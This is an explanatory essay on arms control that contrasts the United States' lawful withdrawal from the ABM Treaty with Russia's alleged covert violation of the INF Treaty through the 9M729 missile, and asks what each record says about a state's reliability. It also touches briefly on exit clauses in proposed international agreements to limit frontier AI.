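# Lawful Treaty Withdrawal and Covert Violation as Evidence of a State's Reliability

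## What the ABM and INF treaties banned, and how a state may leave a treaty

A government that no longer wants to keep an arms control limit can give notice that it is leaving the treaty and withdraw when the notice period ends, as the United States did in 2002 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Or it can stay in the treaty and secretly build a weapon that the treaty forbids. The United States accuses Russia of doing this with its 9M729 cruise missile under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but Russia denies it. The limit fails either way, and a state considering a new agreement with one of these governments has to decide which record should worry it more.

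A state withdraws lawfully from a treaty when it ends its obligations by the treaty's own procedure, giving notice and complying until the notice period ends. It violates a treaty covertly when it does what the treaty forbids while remaining a party, hides this, and denies it when asked. Neither definition depends on motive, so a state may withdraw lawfully for a poor reason or cheat out of real fear. Partners study such conduct to judge a state's reliability, or how far they can count on it. Reliability has three parts: compliance (keeping the limits while a party), persistence (staying in when the treaty becomes more burdensome or the government changes) and candour (telling partners truthfully when it has stopped, or will stop, keeping a limit). On its face, a lawful withdrawal is a failure of persistence alone, while a covert violation is a failure of compliance and candour.

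Scholars have often failed to distinguish lawful withdrawal from violation. In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005) complained that theorists of international relations gave treaty parties only two options, cooperation or defection, and so overlooked states that withdraw according to the rules. He argued that the sanctions, damage to reputation and responses from other parties that such a state faces differ from those faced by a state that violates a treaty.

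### The ABM Treaty

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May, and it entered into force that October. An anti-ballistic missile system uses interceptor missiles, launchers and radars to destroy long-range ballistic missiles in flight. In Article I, each side agreed not to deploy such a defence for its whole territory or lay the base for one. Article III allowed each side to deploy systems in two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol limited each side to one area. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota.

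The State Department (1972) noted in its article-by-article account for the president that the limit would require the United States to give up a second complex, which was already under construction near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

To prevent evasion of the ban, other articles barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, and from upgrading ordinary air-defence missiles to serve as missile defences. The ban on development and testing lengthened the breakout time, the time a state needs to gain a forbidden capability once it stops observing the limit. Each side could still test fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges, with up to fifteen launchers.

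The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to forgo nationwide missile defences because each deterred the other by its ability to strike back after an attack. If one side built such a defence, the other would need more missiles, and more warheads on each, to be sure of getting through, and the first side would then want more interceptors. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* describes this spiral, which looked likely at the time because missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads were ready for deployment. The treaty left each country's retaliatory missiles able to reach their targets, as the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains. In the preamble, both governments said that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. The United States also wanted a further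 treaty on offensive weapons, and indicated that it might leave the ABM Treaty without one.

The ABM treaty had no end date. Each side used its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to check the other's compliance. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or hinder them by deliberate concealment. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, considered questions about compliance.

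### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, abolished a class of weapons, whereas the ABM Treaty had capped one. It required both sides to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, together with the launchers, and never again to possess, produce or flight-test such missiles (Reagan Library, 1987). The ban covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles (State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*).

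The INF Treaty defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, and the range of a new type of cruise missile as the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. A cruise missile able to fly 2,000 kilometres was therefore illegal even if its owner had never flown it further than 400. Once one launcher had held or fired a banned missile, the treaty banned every launcher of that type.

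The treaty also allowed a state to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from land, if it fired the missile at a test site from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and looked different from launchers for ground-based missiles. A long flight from a test site therefore did not by itself prove a violation. An accuser also had to show what kind of launcher had fired the missile, or that the state intended it for ground-based use.

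The INF treaty grew out of the Soviet Union's deployment of the SS-20 from 1977. This mobile missile carried three warheads and had a range of about 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach Western Europe and most of Asia. NATO responded in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision to negotiate while preparing American missiles for Western Europe. It planned to deploy 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, according to the Department of Defense's summary of the treaty. Washington wanted the SS-20s eliminated, and Reagan told the Senate in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) that the two sides would reach zero from starting points that favoured the Soviet Union. Moscow gave up more missiles, but the treaty also removed the American missiles that had arrived in Europe since 1983, and Moscow had opposed any such deployment from the beginning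 of the talks.

At first the treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States treated twelve of its former republics as successors to the treaty, and four of them (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) took an active part in carrying it out. China never joined.

The INF Treaty, like the ABM Treaty, had unlimited duration, but its inspection rights lasted only thirteen years from June 1988. During that time, each side could visit the other's missile sites at short notice and post monitors at the gates of one factory. After 2001, a party that suspected cheating had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, and could raise the matter in a joint commission. A secret programme was therefore easier to run in the treaty's later years than in its early ones.

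### The general law on leaving

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules for treaties. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 54 allows a party to leave as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent after consulting one another. A state that tries to leave without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party, as Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties*. If it stops performing the treaty, it may be in breach.

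Some treaties contain no exit clause. For these, Article 56 presumes that no party may withdraw on its own unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. Helfer calls the article an uneasy compromise. The International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention, had two rival reports on which treaties a state may quit. One of the two rapporteurs, Sir Humphrey Waldock, listed disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. When North Korea tried in 1997 to renounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw from it. A disarmament treaty without an exit clause might well bind its parties in the same way, at least legally.

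A state may also suspend or end a treaty because the other side has committed a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to justify that response. This ground is separate from ordinary withdrawal by notice, but the United States used both when it left the INF Treaty in 2019.

If one party withdraws from a treaty between two states, the treaty ends for both, so the other party is immediately free to build whatever the withdrawing state builds. A covert violation, by contrast, leaves the honest party observing a limit that the other has dropped. A state that cheats and then withdraws lawfully remains legally responsible for what it did while it was a party.

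### The supreme-interests clause

Article XV of each treaty, in almost identical words, lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests." The party must give the other side six months' notice, including a statement of those events. In 1972 the State Department described the ABM Treaty's clause as a type that had become standard in postwar arms control.

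The withdrawing state alone decides whether its supreme interests are in danger. No court has to confirm the finding, and the other party cannot veto the withdrawal. In the United States, the president can make the finding without Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. In December 2001, Senator Joseph Biden doubted that the threats behind the American notice met this standard, but he was not sure that the argument could stop the president, as Boese reported in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*.

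The events must be extraordinary and must concern the treaty's subject, so a trade dispute would not justify abandoning a limit on missile defences. The wording is otherwise broad, and American negotiators relied on that before the ABM Treaty was signed. On 9 May 1972 Ambassador Gerard Smith told the Soviet delegation that if the two sides failed to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, American supreme interests could be in jeopardy, and that this would be a basis for withdrawal. This stretches the meaning of "extraordinary", since the United States could foresee such a failure and date it five years ahead. The statement is listed among the unilateral ones in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), so it committed only the United States.

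Nobody can overrule the decision to withdraw, so the duty to give reasons has a mainly political effect. The withdrawing government must put its case in writing, and its partner, its allies and its own legislature can then examine it.

The six-month notice period runs from the announcement of withdrawal to the day the obligations end. The state must comply until then, so its partner has the notice period plus the breakout time as warning of a new weapon. In a covert violation, the breakout begins in secret, so the partner has only the breakout time left when it discovers the programme, which may be none.

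Other treaties set different exit terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found notice periods of three months in New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required no reason for leaving once a minimum term had passed. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice, and a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends.

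Even a treaty of unlimited duration may include an exit clause, which Helfer treats as a tool for managing risk. A government cannot know what weapons or enemies it will face in thirty years, and it will sign more readily if it can undo a mistake. Finke adds that a state is more likely to violate an agreement it finds too confining, so a lawful exit may reduce some of the pressure to cheat. But an easy exit also makes the promise less valuable to everyone who relies on it, and Helfer quotes an older view of withdrawal as "a mask for anarchy". He argues that exit can damage cooperation but can also support it, because where secret shirking is often possible, a state that announces its departure and submits to scrutiny shows a kind of respect for the rules. The supreme-interests clause is a compromise, since its wording sets a high bar for withdrawal but its procedure demands little.

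The same clause now appears in proposals to limit the development of artificial intelligence. Finke recommends letting a party withdraw from such an agreement over extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Governments negotiating on those terms will have to judge beforehand which of them are likely to withdraw and which are likely to stay in and cheat. Past conduct under arms control treaties is some of the evidence they have.

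## Lawful withdrawal: the American exit from the ABM Treaty

The United States left the ABM Treaty so that it could build a defence of its whole territory, which Article I forbade. Congress had adopted this goal before George W. Bush became president. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999, which passed by a large majority, committed the country to deploy a defence against limited missile attack as soon as the technology allowed (Kile, *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, a chapter of a 2002 yearbook). The Act's supporters were concerned about an attack with a few long-range missiles by a state such as North Korea or Iraq.

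President Bill Clinton's administration asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow such a defence, with 100 interceptors at a single site in Alaska. The proposed text, in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'*, would also have let each side put one more missile-defence radar anywhere on its territory. Russia did not agree. Bush said during his election campaign that the United States would withdraw if Russia refused amendments, according to Boese's *Bush Pushes New Strategic Framework, Missile Defenses*.

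### From the first directive to the notice

In February 2001, less than a month after taking office, Bush issued a directive that set the goal of amending or leaving the treaty, according to Lynn Rusten's case study of the withdrawal for the National Defense University. This was probably National Security Presidential Directive 4, "Transforming Deterrence", dated 15 February. The directive was still classified when Smith (2008) listed it in *Nuclear Posture Review/New Triad*, a memo for the presidential transition, so outsiders know its contents only from secondhand accounts. Also in February 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell said the administration would listen to allies' concerns but would not "get knocked off the track". The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, asked how anyone could hold genuine consultations about a programme on those terms.

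In *Remarks at the National Defense University* on 1 May, Bush (2001) argued that the most urgent threat now came from a small number of missiles in the hands of irresponsible states, and that the United States had to move beyond the treaty's constraints. He promised allies "real consultations" and said he was not bringing them "unilateral decisions already made". American delegations then visited 19 countries in nine days, including Russia and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Consultations Abroad Yield Little Progress*. Bush announced that he and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had agreed on 16 June to begin regular consultations on security (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2001).

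By August senior officials were openly discussing withdrawal. In a television interview on 17 August, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the United States "would have to give notice" if it and Russia did not establish a new relationship that put the treaty behind them (Fox News, 2015). John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, indicated that Russia had a matter of months to agree to changes.

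The attacks of 11 September removed much of the opposition in Congress. Senate Democrats had added a provision to the defence bill that barred tests that would breach the treaty unless Congress approved them. Kile writes that they dropped their objections after the attacks to show unity on national security.

The administration proposed that both countries withdraw together, and Russia refused. Rusten found that Moscow was nevertheless open to amending the treaty. Edward Ifft, the last American commissioner on the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission, recalls in *The Demise of the ABM Treaty* (2019) that Russia showed no flexibility at the commission's final session in Geneva. He also recalls that the American side was vague about how the treaty could survive, and had signalled that it would make further demands even if Russia met the first ones. Both accounts may be accurate, because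 Ifft describes only the Geneva talks, which he thinks had little effect on either capital.

The American ambassador in Moscow delivered the notice on the morning of 13 December 2001. Ifft had learned of it around midnight, and about two hours after the delivery he told the other delegations, who were visibly shocked. Putin said on television that American leaders had repeatedly spoken of withdrawing and that the decision had not surprised him. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, as Bush (2002) confirmed in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

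### The notice and the terms of Article XV

The United States met the six-month requirement exactly. It also had to notify the other party, but the Soviet Union no longer existed. In 1997 American and former Soviet representatives had signed a memorandum that recognised Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as joint successors to the treaty, but the Senate never approved it, and some officials in the Bush administration recognised only Russia. The administration sent the same note to all four, so none of them could complain that it had not been notified.

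The note also had to state the extraordinary events. Its full text is in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001). The administration wrote that since 1972 a number of states and non-state groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some were prepared to use them against the United States. It added that a number of states were developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ones, to deliver these weapons. The administration declared that these events directly threatened American territory and security and jeopardized the country's supreme interests.

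The note did not name any hostile state or mention 11 September. It came closest in the remark that the willingness to use weapons of mass destruction "has recently been demonstrated". The remark fits the September attacks poorly, because the hijackers used airliners, and would better fit the anthrax letters of that autumn.

The spread of long-range missiles clearly relates to the subject of a treaty on missile defence. Terrorism has a weaker connection, since no terrorist group was known to have such a missile. The requirement that events be "extraordinary" is harder to meet. A gradual spread of weapons over three decades is more a trend than an event, and Bush had said in May that proliferation already worried the United States during the Cold War, though as a distant threat. A strict reader could therefore accept every fact in the note and still doubt that it met the standard.

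Few lawyers went that far. *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* (Christol, 2002) found agreement that the United States had a legal right to give notice, but identified the grounds as the September attacks and the end of the Cold War. The American note cites neither as the threat, and mentions the Soviet Union's disappearance only to describe the better relations that followed.

The administration could have tried to leave the treaty in other ways. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong* claimed that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, which would have made notice unnecessary. General treaty law also lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. Kirgis (2001), in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, thought at first that Bush was preparing this argument. The United States would have had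 to show, among other things, that the parties had not foreseen the change and that the old circumstances had been an essential basis of their consent. The administration avoided that burden by using Article XV, but it had to stay in the treaty for six more months.

### Whether the stated reason was a pretext

Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, centred his case on the September 11 attacks, which he said had made "all too clear" that the greatest threats came from terrorists and rogue states. Yet seven months before the attacks he had recorded the aim of amending or leaving the treaty, and he had campaigned on it before that. The attacks therefore cannot have been the origin of the policy, and a missile defence would not have stopped them.

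Critics also argued that the treaty was not yet an obstacle to missile defence. Senator Joseph Biden saw no urgency, arguing that the United States was least vulnerable to a long-range missile from another country because the attacker would be identified and annihilated in return. Philip Coyle, who had directed the Pentagon's office for operational testing, argued in an article published by PBS that the treaty was not yet holding back the technology. In August 2000 his office had found the technology too immature to judge how well a defence would work or to set realistic deployment dates. According to the Arms Control Association, the physicist Lisbeth Gronlund also considered withdrawal unnecessary in the near future.

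These critics understated how soon the programme would conflict with the treaty. PBS (2001) reported that the next step was to build silos in Alaska the following spring. The administration also wanted to test defences based on ships and aircraft, which the treaty forbade. It could reasonably want to know early whether such systems would work. These facts explain why it wanted to be free of the treaty by mid-2002, but they do not show that an attack was likely.

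The reason given in the note does not look much like a pretext. The administration cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction, as Bush had on 1 May and again to NATO leaders on 13 June, three months before the attacks (Bush 2001, *Excerpted remarks to the North Atlantic Council*). Congress had acted on the same concern in 1999. The administration also gave this reason in private. According to The Washington Times (2003), Bush named North Korea in an unpublished directive of December 2002 as a state pursuing long-range missiles to coerce the United States. The directive came after the withdrawal, so it is weaker evidence of his motives in 2001, but it is consistent with what he said before the attacks.

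The 11 September attacks made the withdrawal easier to defend at home. Bush came close to acknowledging this on 11 December, when he told cadets in South Carolina that the attacks had made the need for missile defence "even more clear" (Los Angeles Times, 2001). His speeches, unlike the formal notice of withdrawal, gave the attacks more weight than the history of the decision supports.

The consultations are harder to defend. If the aim was settled in February, the allies Bush consulted in May could influence how the United States escaped the treaty's limits, but probably not whether it did. His assurance that he had made no unilateral decisions was true in the narrow sense that the treaty could still be amended, but allies could fairly have taken it as a promise of more than that.

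### A clause that lets a state judge its own case

Lawyers call a clause like Article XV self-judging because the withdrawing state alone decides whether the clause's standard is met. Before the United States gave notice, several lawyers debated in responses to Kirgis's article how far this discretion went.

André de Hoogh, a Dutch lecturer in international law, pointed to North Korea, which announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty under a clause with almost the same wording. The United States, Britain and Russia questioned whether its reasons were extraordinary events related to that treaty, and the UN Security Council called on it to reconsider. De Hoogh asked why the world's most powerful state should enjoy more freedom than a small one whose security was more fragile. He thought the International Court of Justice could rule on the events if it had jurisdiction,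 but the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of that jurisdiction.

David Sloss, an American law professor who had worked on the North Korean case in government, replied that nobody had disputed North Korea's legal right to decide for itself. He recalled that the three governments had reminded it of its duty to explain and had otherwise applied political pressure, and he said Russia could do the same to the United States. Cédric van Assche, a Belgian researcher, thought a court could still determine whether the extraordinary events had happened.

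Under Van Assche's distinction, good faith still has a limited role. A government that invents a missile programme in order to leave a treaty has not honestly made the decision the clause requires, whereas one that overreacts to a real programme has made that decision, even if it may have judged badly. The United States met this modest standard, because other states were developing long-range missiles and the administration had been worried about them for months.

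Such a modest test gives the other party little protection. Some state is almost always building missiles or seeking nuclear weapons, so a party that wants to leave can usually find events to cite. Kirgis warned in December 2001 that if Russia accepted the American justification, other countries might treat it as a precedent for leaving treaties with similar clauses. The notice period, which the other party can measure, is therefore more useful to it than the stated threshold.

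### The last six months under the treaty

In October 2001 Rumsfeld postponed tests to avoid breaking the treaty, even though the United States openly intended to get out of it. In June he had given Russia some reason to expect a breach by telling NATO ministers that planned tests would soon start "bumping up" against the treaty, and that this would not deter the administration from carrying them out. Kile counts three postponed tests and Rusten two. In one of them, a ship's radar would have tracked an interceptor while a radar at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California tracked the target missile, and the treaty prohibited both uses.

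The available evidence indicates, but does not prove, that the United States kept the treaty's limits until the last day. After the notice, a senior official told reporters that the United States could not conduct prohibited tests for another six months, according to The Independent. Ifft, who returned to Geneva in June 2002 to close the commission's files, mentions no Russian complaint of a breach during the notice period. The 2002 defence budget included about $600 million for systems to hit missiles soon after launch, some of them based in the air, at sea or in space. Spending the money did not in itself break the treaty, because the ban on developing such systems did not extend to research. The two governments had argued about the boundary between research and development since the 1980s, when the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty.

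In six months, Russia could decide which existing missiles to keep and negotiate over the rest, but it could not design a new missile or build a national defence of its own. Russian officials had already warned in August that they might put several warheads on missiles that carried one.

The long time the United States needed to build a working defence also protected Russia, more than the six-month notice period did. The planned test site in Alaska, with silos for five interceptors, was not due for completion until the end of 2004, two and a half years after the treaty ended, and flight tests were scheduled into 2006. Even then, five interceptors would have made little difference against Russia's arsenal.

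### Russia's response

Putin answered in a televised statement on the day of the notice. In the statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13*, he acknowledged that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances but called the decision mistaken. He said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences. He warned against a "legal vacuum" and called for a binding agreement to reduce each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. Powell took Putin's response as evidence that no arms race would follow. General Anatoly Kvashnin, the chief of the Russian General Staff, considered the military problem soluble. However, he thought the withdrawal would free other states to act and could start a new round of the arms race.

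The first treaty lost as a result of the American withdrawal was START II, a 1993 agreement that would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one warhead. Russia's parliament had made START II's entry into force conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. In June 2002, as the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. Russia could now keep its multiple-warhead missiles, which are well suited to overwhelming a missile defence.

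By then the two presidents had signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty of 24 May 2002, which required each country to reduce its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Its ceiling was lower than START II's, but it did not restore the ban on multiple warheads. The two governments also confirmed in the treaty that START I remained in force, although some critics had expected it to collapse as well.

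Russian officials later took a harsher view, describing some of Russia's new and more exotic weapons as an answer to American missile defences that no treaty limited. Ifft reports that many in Moscow trace the breakdown of relations with the West to the ABM withdrawal. He finds the military argument weak, because by 2019 the United States had tested and deployed less than he would have expected, and much of Russia's programme replaced ageing weapons or made up for a decade of neglect. But he notes that Washington refused to give assurances about future defences, which let Russian planners assume the worst.

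Putin's calm in 2001 counts against the later claim but does not refute it, because he was judging the limited defence that the United States then planned. Russian critics already worried that American defences would keep growing while Russia's own forces shrank for lack of money, and the treaty had been the only legal barrier to that growth. The withdrawal gives Russia a plausible reason for wanting weapons that can evade defences, but it does not excuse breaching another treaty that Russia had chosen to remain in.

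### Compliance, persistence and candour

The United States had a good record of compliance while the treaty bound it, and the postponed tests are the best evidence of this. The administration disliked the treaty and had the votes and public support to ignore it after September, but still arranged its programme around the limits. A partner could infer that American officials treated a treaty in force as a constraint, at least where a breach would have been easy to see. Missile tests are hard to hide, so this conduct is weaker evidence of how the United States would behave under a limit that others could not monitor.

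The United States showed poor persistence. It cited no Russian violation in its withdrawal note, and Russia wanted the treaty to continue. The treaty had lasted through six presidencies before George W. Bush gave notice in his first year. The change of government was decisive, since Clinton had faced the same law and much the same missile threat but tried to amend the treaty without leaving it. Yet Congress had voted for a national missile defence two years before Bush took office, so a different winner in 2000 might only have delayed the conflict with the treaty.

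The United States told Russia when it would stop observing the treaty's limits and kept to that date. American officials had raised the possibility of withdrawal for months, and Bush discussed it with Putin at several meetings. Officials were less open with allies about how much remained undecided, and Bush's public emphasis on 11 September obscured how old the policy was. But neither fault misled Russia about which limits the United States was observing.

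## Covert violation: Russia's 9M729 missile

From December 2001, Russia knew the day on which the United States would stop observing the ABM Treaty's limits. American officials say they had to find out for themselves that Russia had stopped observing a limit in the INF Treaty, and that Russia denied it until the treaty ended. The dispute concerns the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that NATO calls the SSC-8 and can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Russia says the missile can fly at most 480 kilometres, just short of the 500 at which the treaty's ban began. The United States says it can fly much further.

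### The American account

Daniel Coats, then the director of national intelligence, gave reporters the fullest public account in late November 2018 (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). He said that Russia had begun developing the missile in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. The Novator design bureau, which was developing similar cruise missiles at the time, did the work. Flight tests began in the late 2000s, and by 2015 Russia had completed a full test programme.

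According to Coats, Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Russia now had a missile that could fly a forbidden distance and launch from a vehicle, without having tested both in one flight.

The treaty allowed naval and air-launched missiles to be tested from fixed launchers, and this exception could provide cover for tests of the 9M729. Russia was developing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, so a long flight from the fixed launcher could pass for a test of a naval weapon. A short flight from a mobile launcher could pass for a test of the 9M728, an older ground-launched missile that the treaty allowed. To prove a violation, an accuser had to show that both launchers had fired the same missile. The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, said this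 would probably require advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight.

If Russia always meant the missile for use on land, the exception never applied and the first long flight was already a breach. The short flights were also illegal, because the treaty judged a cruise missile by how far it could fly, even if a test flight was shorter.

Coats, speaking for the accusing government, hedged on Russia's intentions. He said that the test programme "appeared purposefully designed" to disguise the missile, and that Russia "probably assumed" its permitted missiles would provide enough cover.

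### Detection and denial

American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the Obama administration began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011. The administration first raised the matter with Russia in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department publicly said in its annual compliance report that Russia had violated the treaty.

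The report did not name the missile, describe a test or say when the violation had happened. The Federation of American Scientists guessed in *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) that the missile was the R-500, another name for the 9M728. That December an American under secretary of state, Rose Gottemoeller, said it was a different missile. The Federation also warned that the lack of detail would let Russian officials dismiss the accusation as unsubstantiated. It suggested that the finding had taken six years because intelligence analysts had disagreed or because the early flights had stayed under 500 kilometres. Coats's later account suggests that analysts may also have needed time to connect the flights from the two launchers.

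The United States gave Russia more information about the missile than it gave the public. By 2018, according to State Department reports, this included the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. The treaty's joint commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. Russia deployed the missile between those meetings. The Congressional Research Service dates the first deployment to December 2016, with one unit at the Kapustin Yar test site and another at a base elsewhere in Russia.

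In December 2017 an American official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* (2017) reported that the Trump administration complained at the same time that Russia would not discuss the violation "in any meaningful way". Coats said that Russia had not acknowledged the missile's existence until the United States published its name, and that Russian officials then immediately accepted that it existed but said it could not reach the forbidden range. He was probably describing private talks, because Russia did not admit the missile's existence in public until November 2018, according to The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts Of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* (2019).

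One possible innocent explanation for the change is that the accusation was too vague for Russia to know which of its missiles the United States meant. Russia could reasonably have said so in 2014. That explanation is harder to believe once the United States had supplied the chassis designation and the manufacturers' names, which it seems to have done before December 2017.

### Russia's case

Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, called the American claims "fabrications" at a briefing on 26 November 2018. He said the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the short-range Iskander-M system and had flown less than 480 kilometres when Russia fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017. The Russian state news agency TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018) reports that he also said Washington had supplied no objective data on the alleged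 tests. The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* reports his complaint that Russia had almost finished answering the latest American questions when President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty.

On 23 January 2019 Russia invited foreign military attachés and journalists to an exhibition centre near Moscow to see the 9M729. Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile and artillery forces, said that a more powerful warhead and a new guidance system made the missile longer and heavier than the 9M728 and cut its maximum range by 10 kilometres, to 480 kilometres, TASS reported. He insisted that the booster, cruise engine and fuel tank were unchanged, according to Voice of America. A cutaway diagram at the briefing matched his account, and *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*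 (2019), a post on a blog about Russian nuclear forces, gave the difference in length as 0.53 metres. Russia had also built a new launcher that carried four missiles instead of two (TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*).

This account is coherent, because a heavier missile with the same engine and fuel should fly slightly less far. But it does not answer the main American allegation. The flight Ryabkov cited took place in 2017, about two years after the test programme Coats described had ended, so its short range is compatible with both accounts. Coats said that Russia had refused to answer questions about the earlier long flights from the fixed launcher.

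Coats thought Russia kept asking for evidence in order to learn how the United States had detected the tests. He may have been right, but an innocent government would also have asked for evidence, so the requests prove little. Ryabkov's complaint about data may have been partly fair, because test coordinates identify the flights in question but do not prove how far a missile flew.

Russia also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to leave a treaty it no longer wanted, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse US Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile* (2019). The charge is plausible against some officials in the Trump administration, which by then wanted to leave, but it does not explain why the Obama administration found Russia in violation in 2014. The Obama administration said that the treaty served American interests and spent years trying to bring Russia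 back into compliance, so it had little reason to invent a violation.

### What outsiders could check

The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019) noted that the visitors in January 2019 saw a launcher and launch canisters, but not the missile itself. They could judge the length of a canister but could not measure a fuel tank or watch a flight. American and NATO officials stayed away, dismissing the display as public relations. American officials also argued, correctly, that a stationary canister could not answer questions about range, though they would have lost little by attending.

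A week earlier in Geneva, Russia had reportedly offered to show that the missile could not reach the banned range if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, so nobody learned whether Russia would have allowed a test that could settle the matter.

The United States published no flight measurements and never gave an official range for the missile. In DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*, Steven Pifer, an arms control expert at the Brookings Institution, called his own figure of 2,000 kilometres "just an estimate". He doubted that Russia would break a treaty for a missile that only slightly exceeded 500 kilometres, which is a sensible argument about motive but not evidence of the missile's capability.

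Other analysts, including Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the range at about 2,500 kilometres. Agreement between such estimates can be misleading. Kristensen and colleagues warn that government and private reports on Russian weapons often cite one another, and that much of the information comes from the American military, which tends to prefer worst-case figures.

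The Diplomat suggested that the United States kept its evidence secret to protect intelligence sources and methods. The United States reportedly shared some of it with European allies. NATO's support for the finding carries some weight because allied governments had seen more evidence than the public had, but they did not reach the finding independently.

The size of the force is also uncertain. American intelligence sources said in December 2018 that Russia had deployed four battalions with nearly 100 missiles, including spares. Kristensen and colleagues still assume four battalions in 2026, with four launchers each. Each launcher carries four missiles, which makes 64 before reloads. They think the battalions share bases with ordinary Iskander units, and they have found no public confirmation that Russia has added a fifth battalion.

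### The missile in Ukraine

The first public evidence of how far the missile flies came from the war in Ukraine, six years after the treaty ended. On 31 October 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* quoted Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, as saying that Russia had used the 9M729 against his country. Another senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched it 23 times since August 2025 and twice in 2022. A military source said that a missile fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

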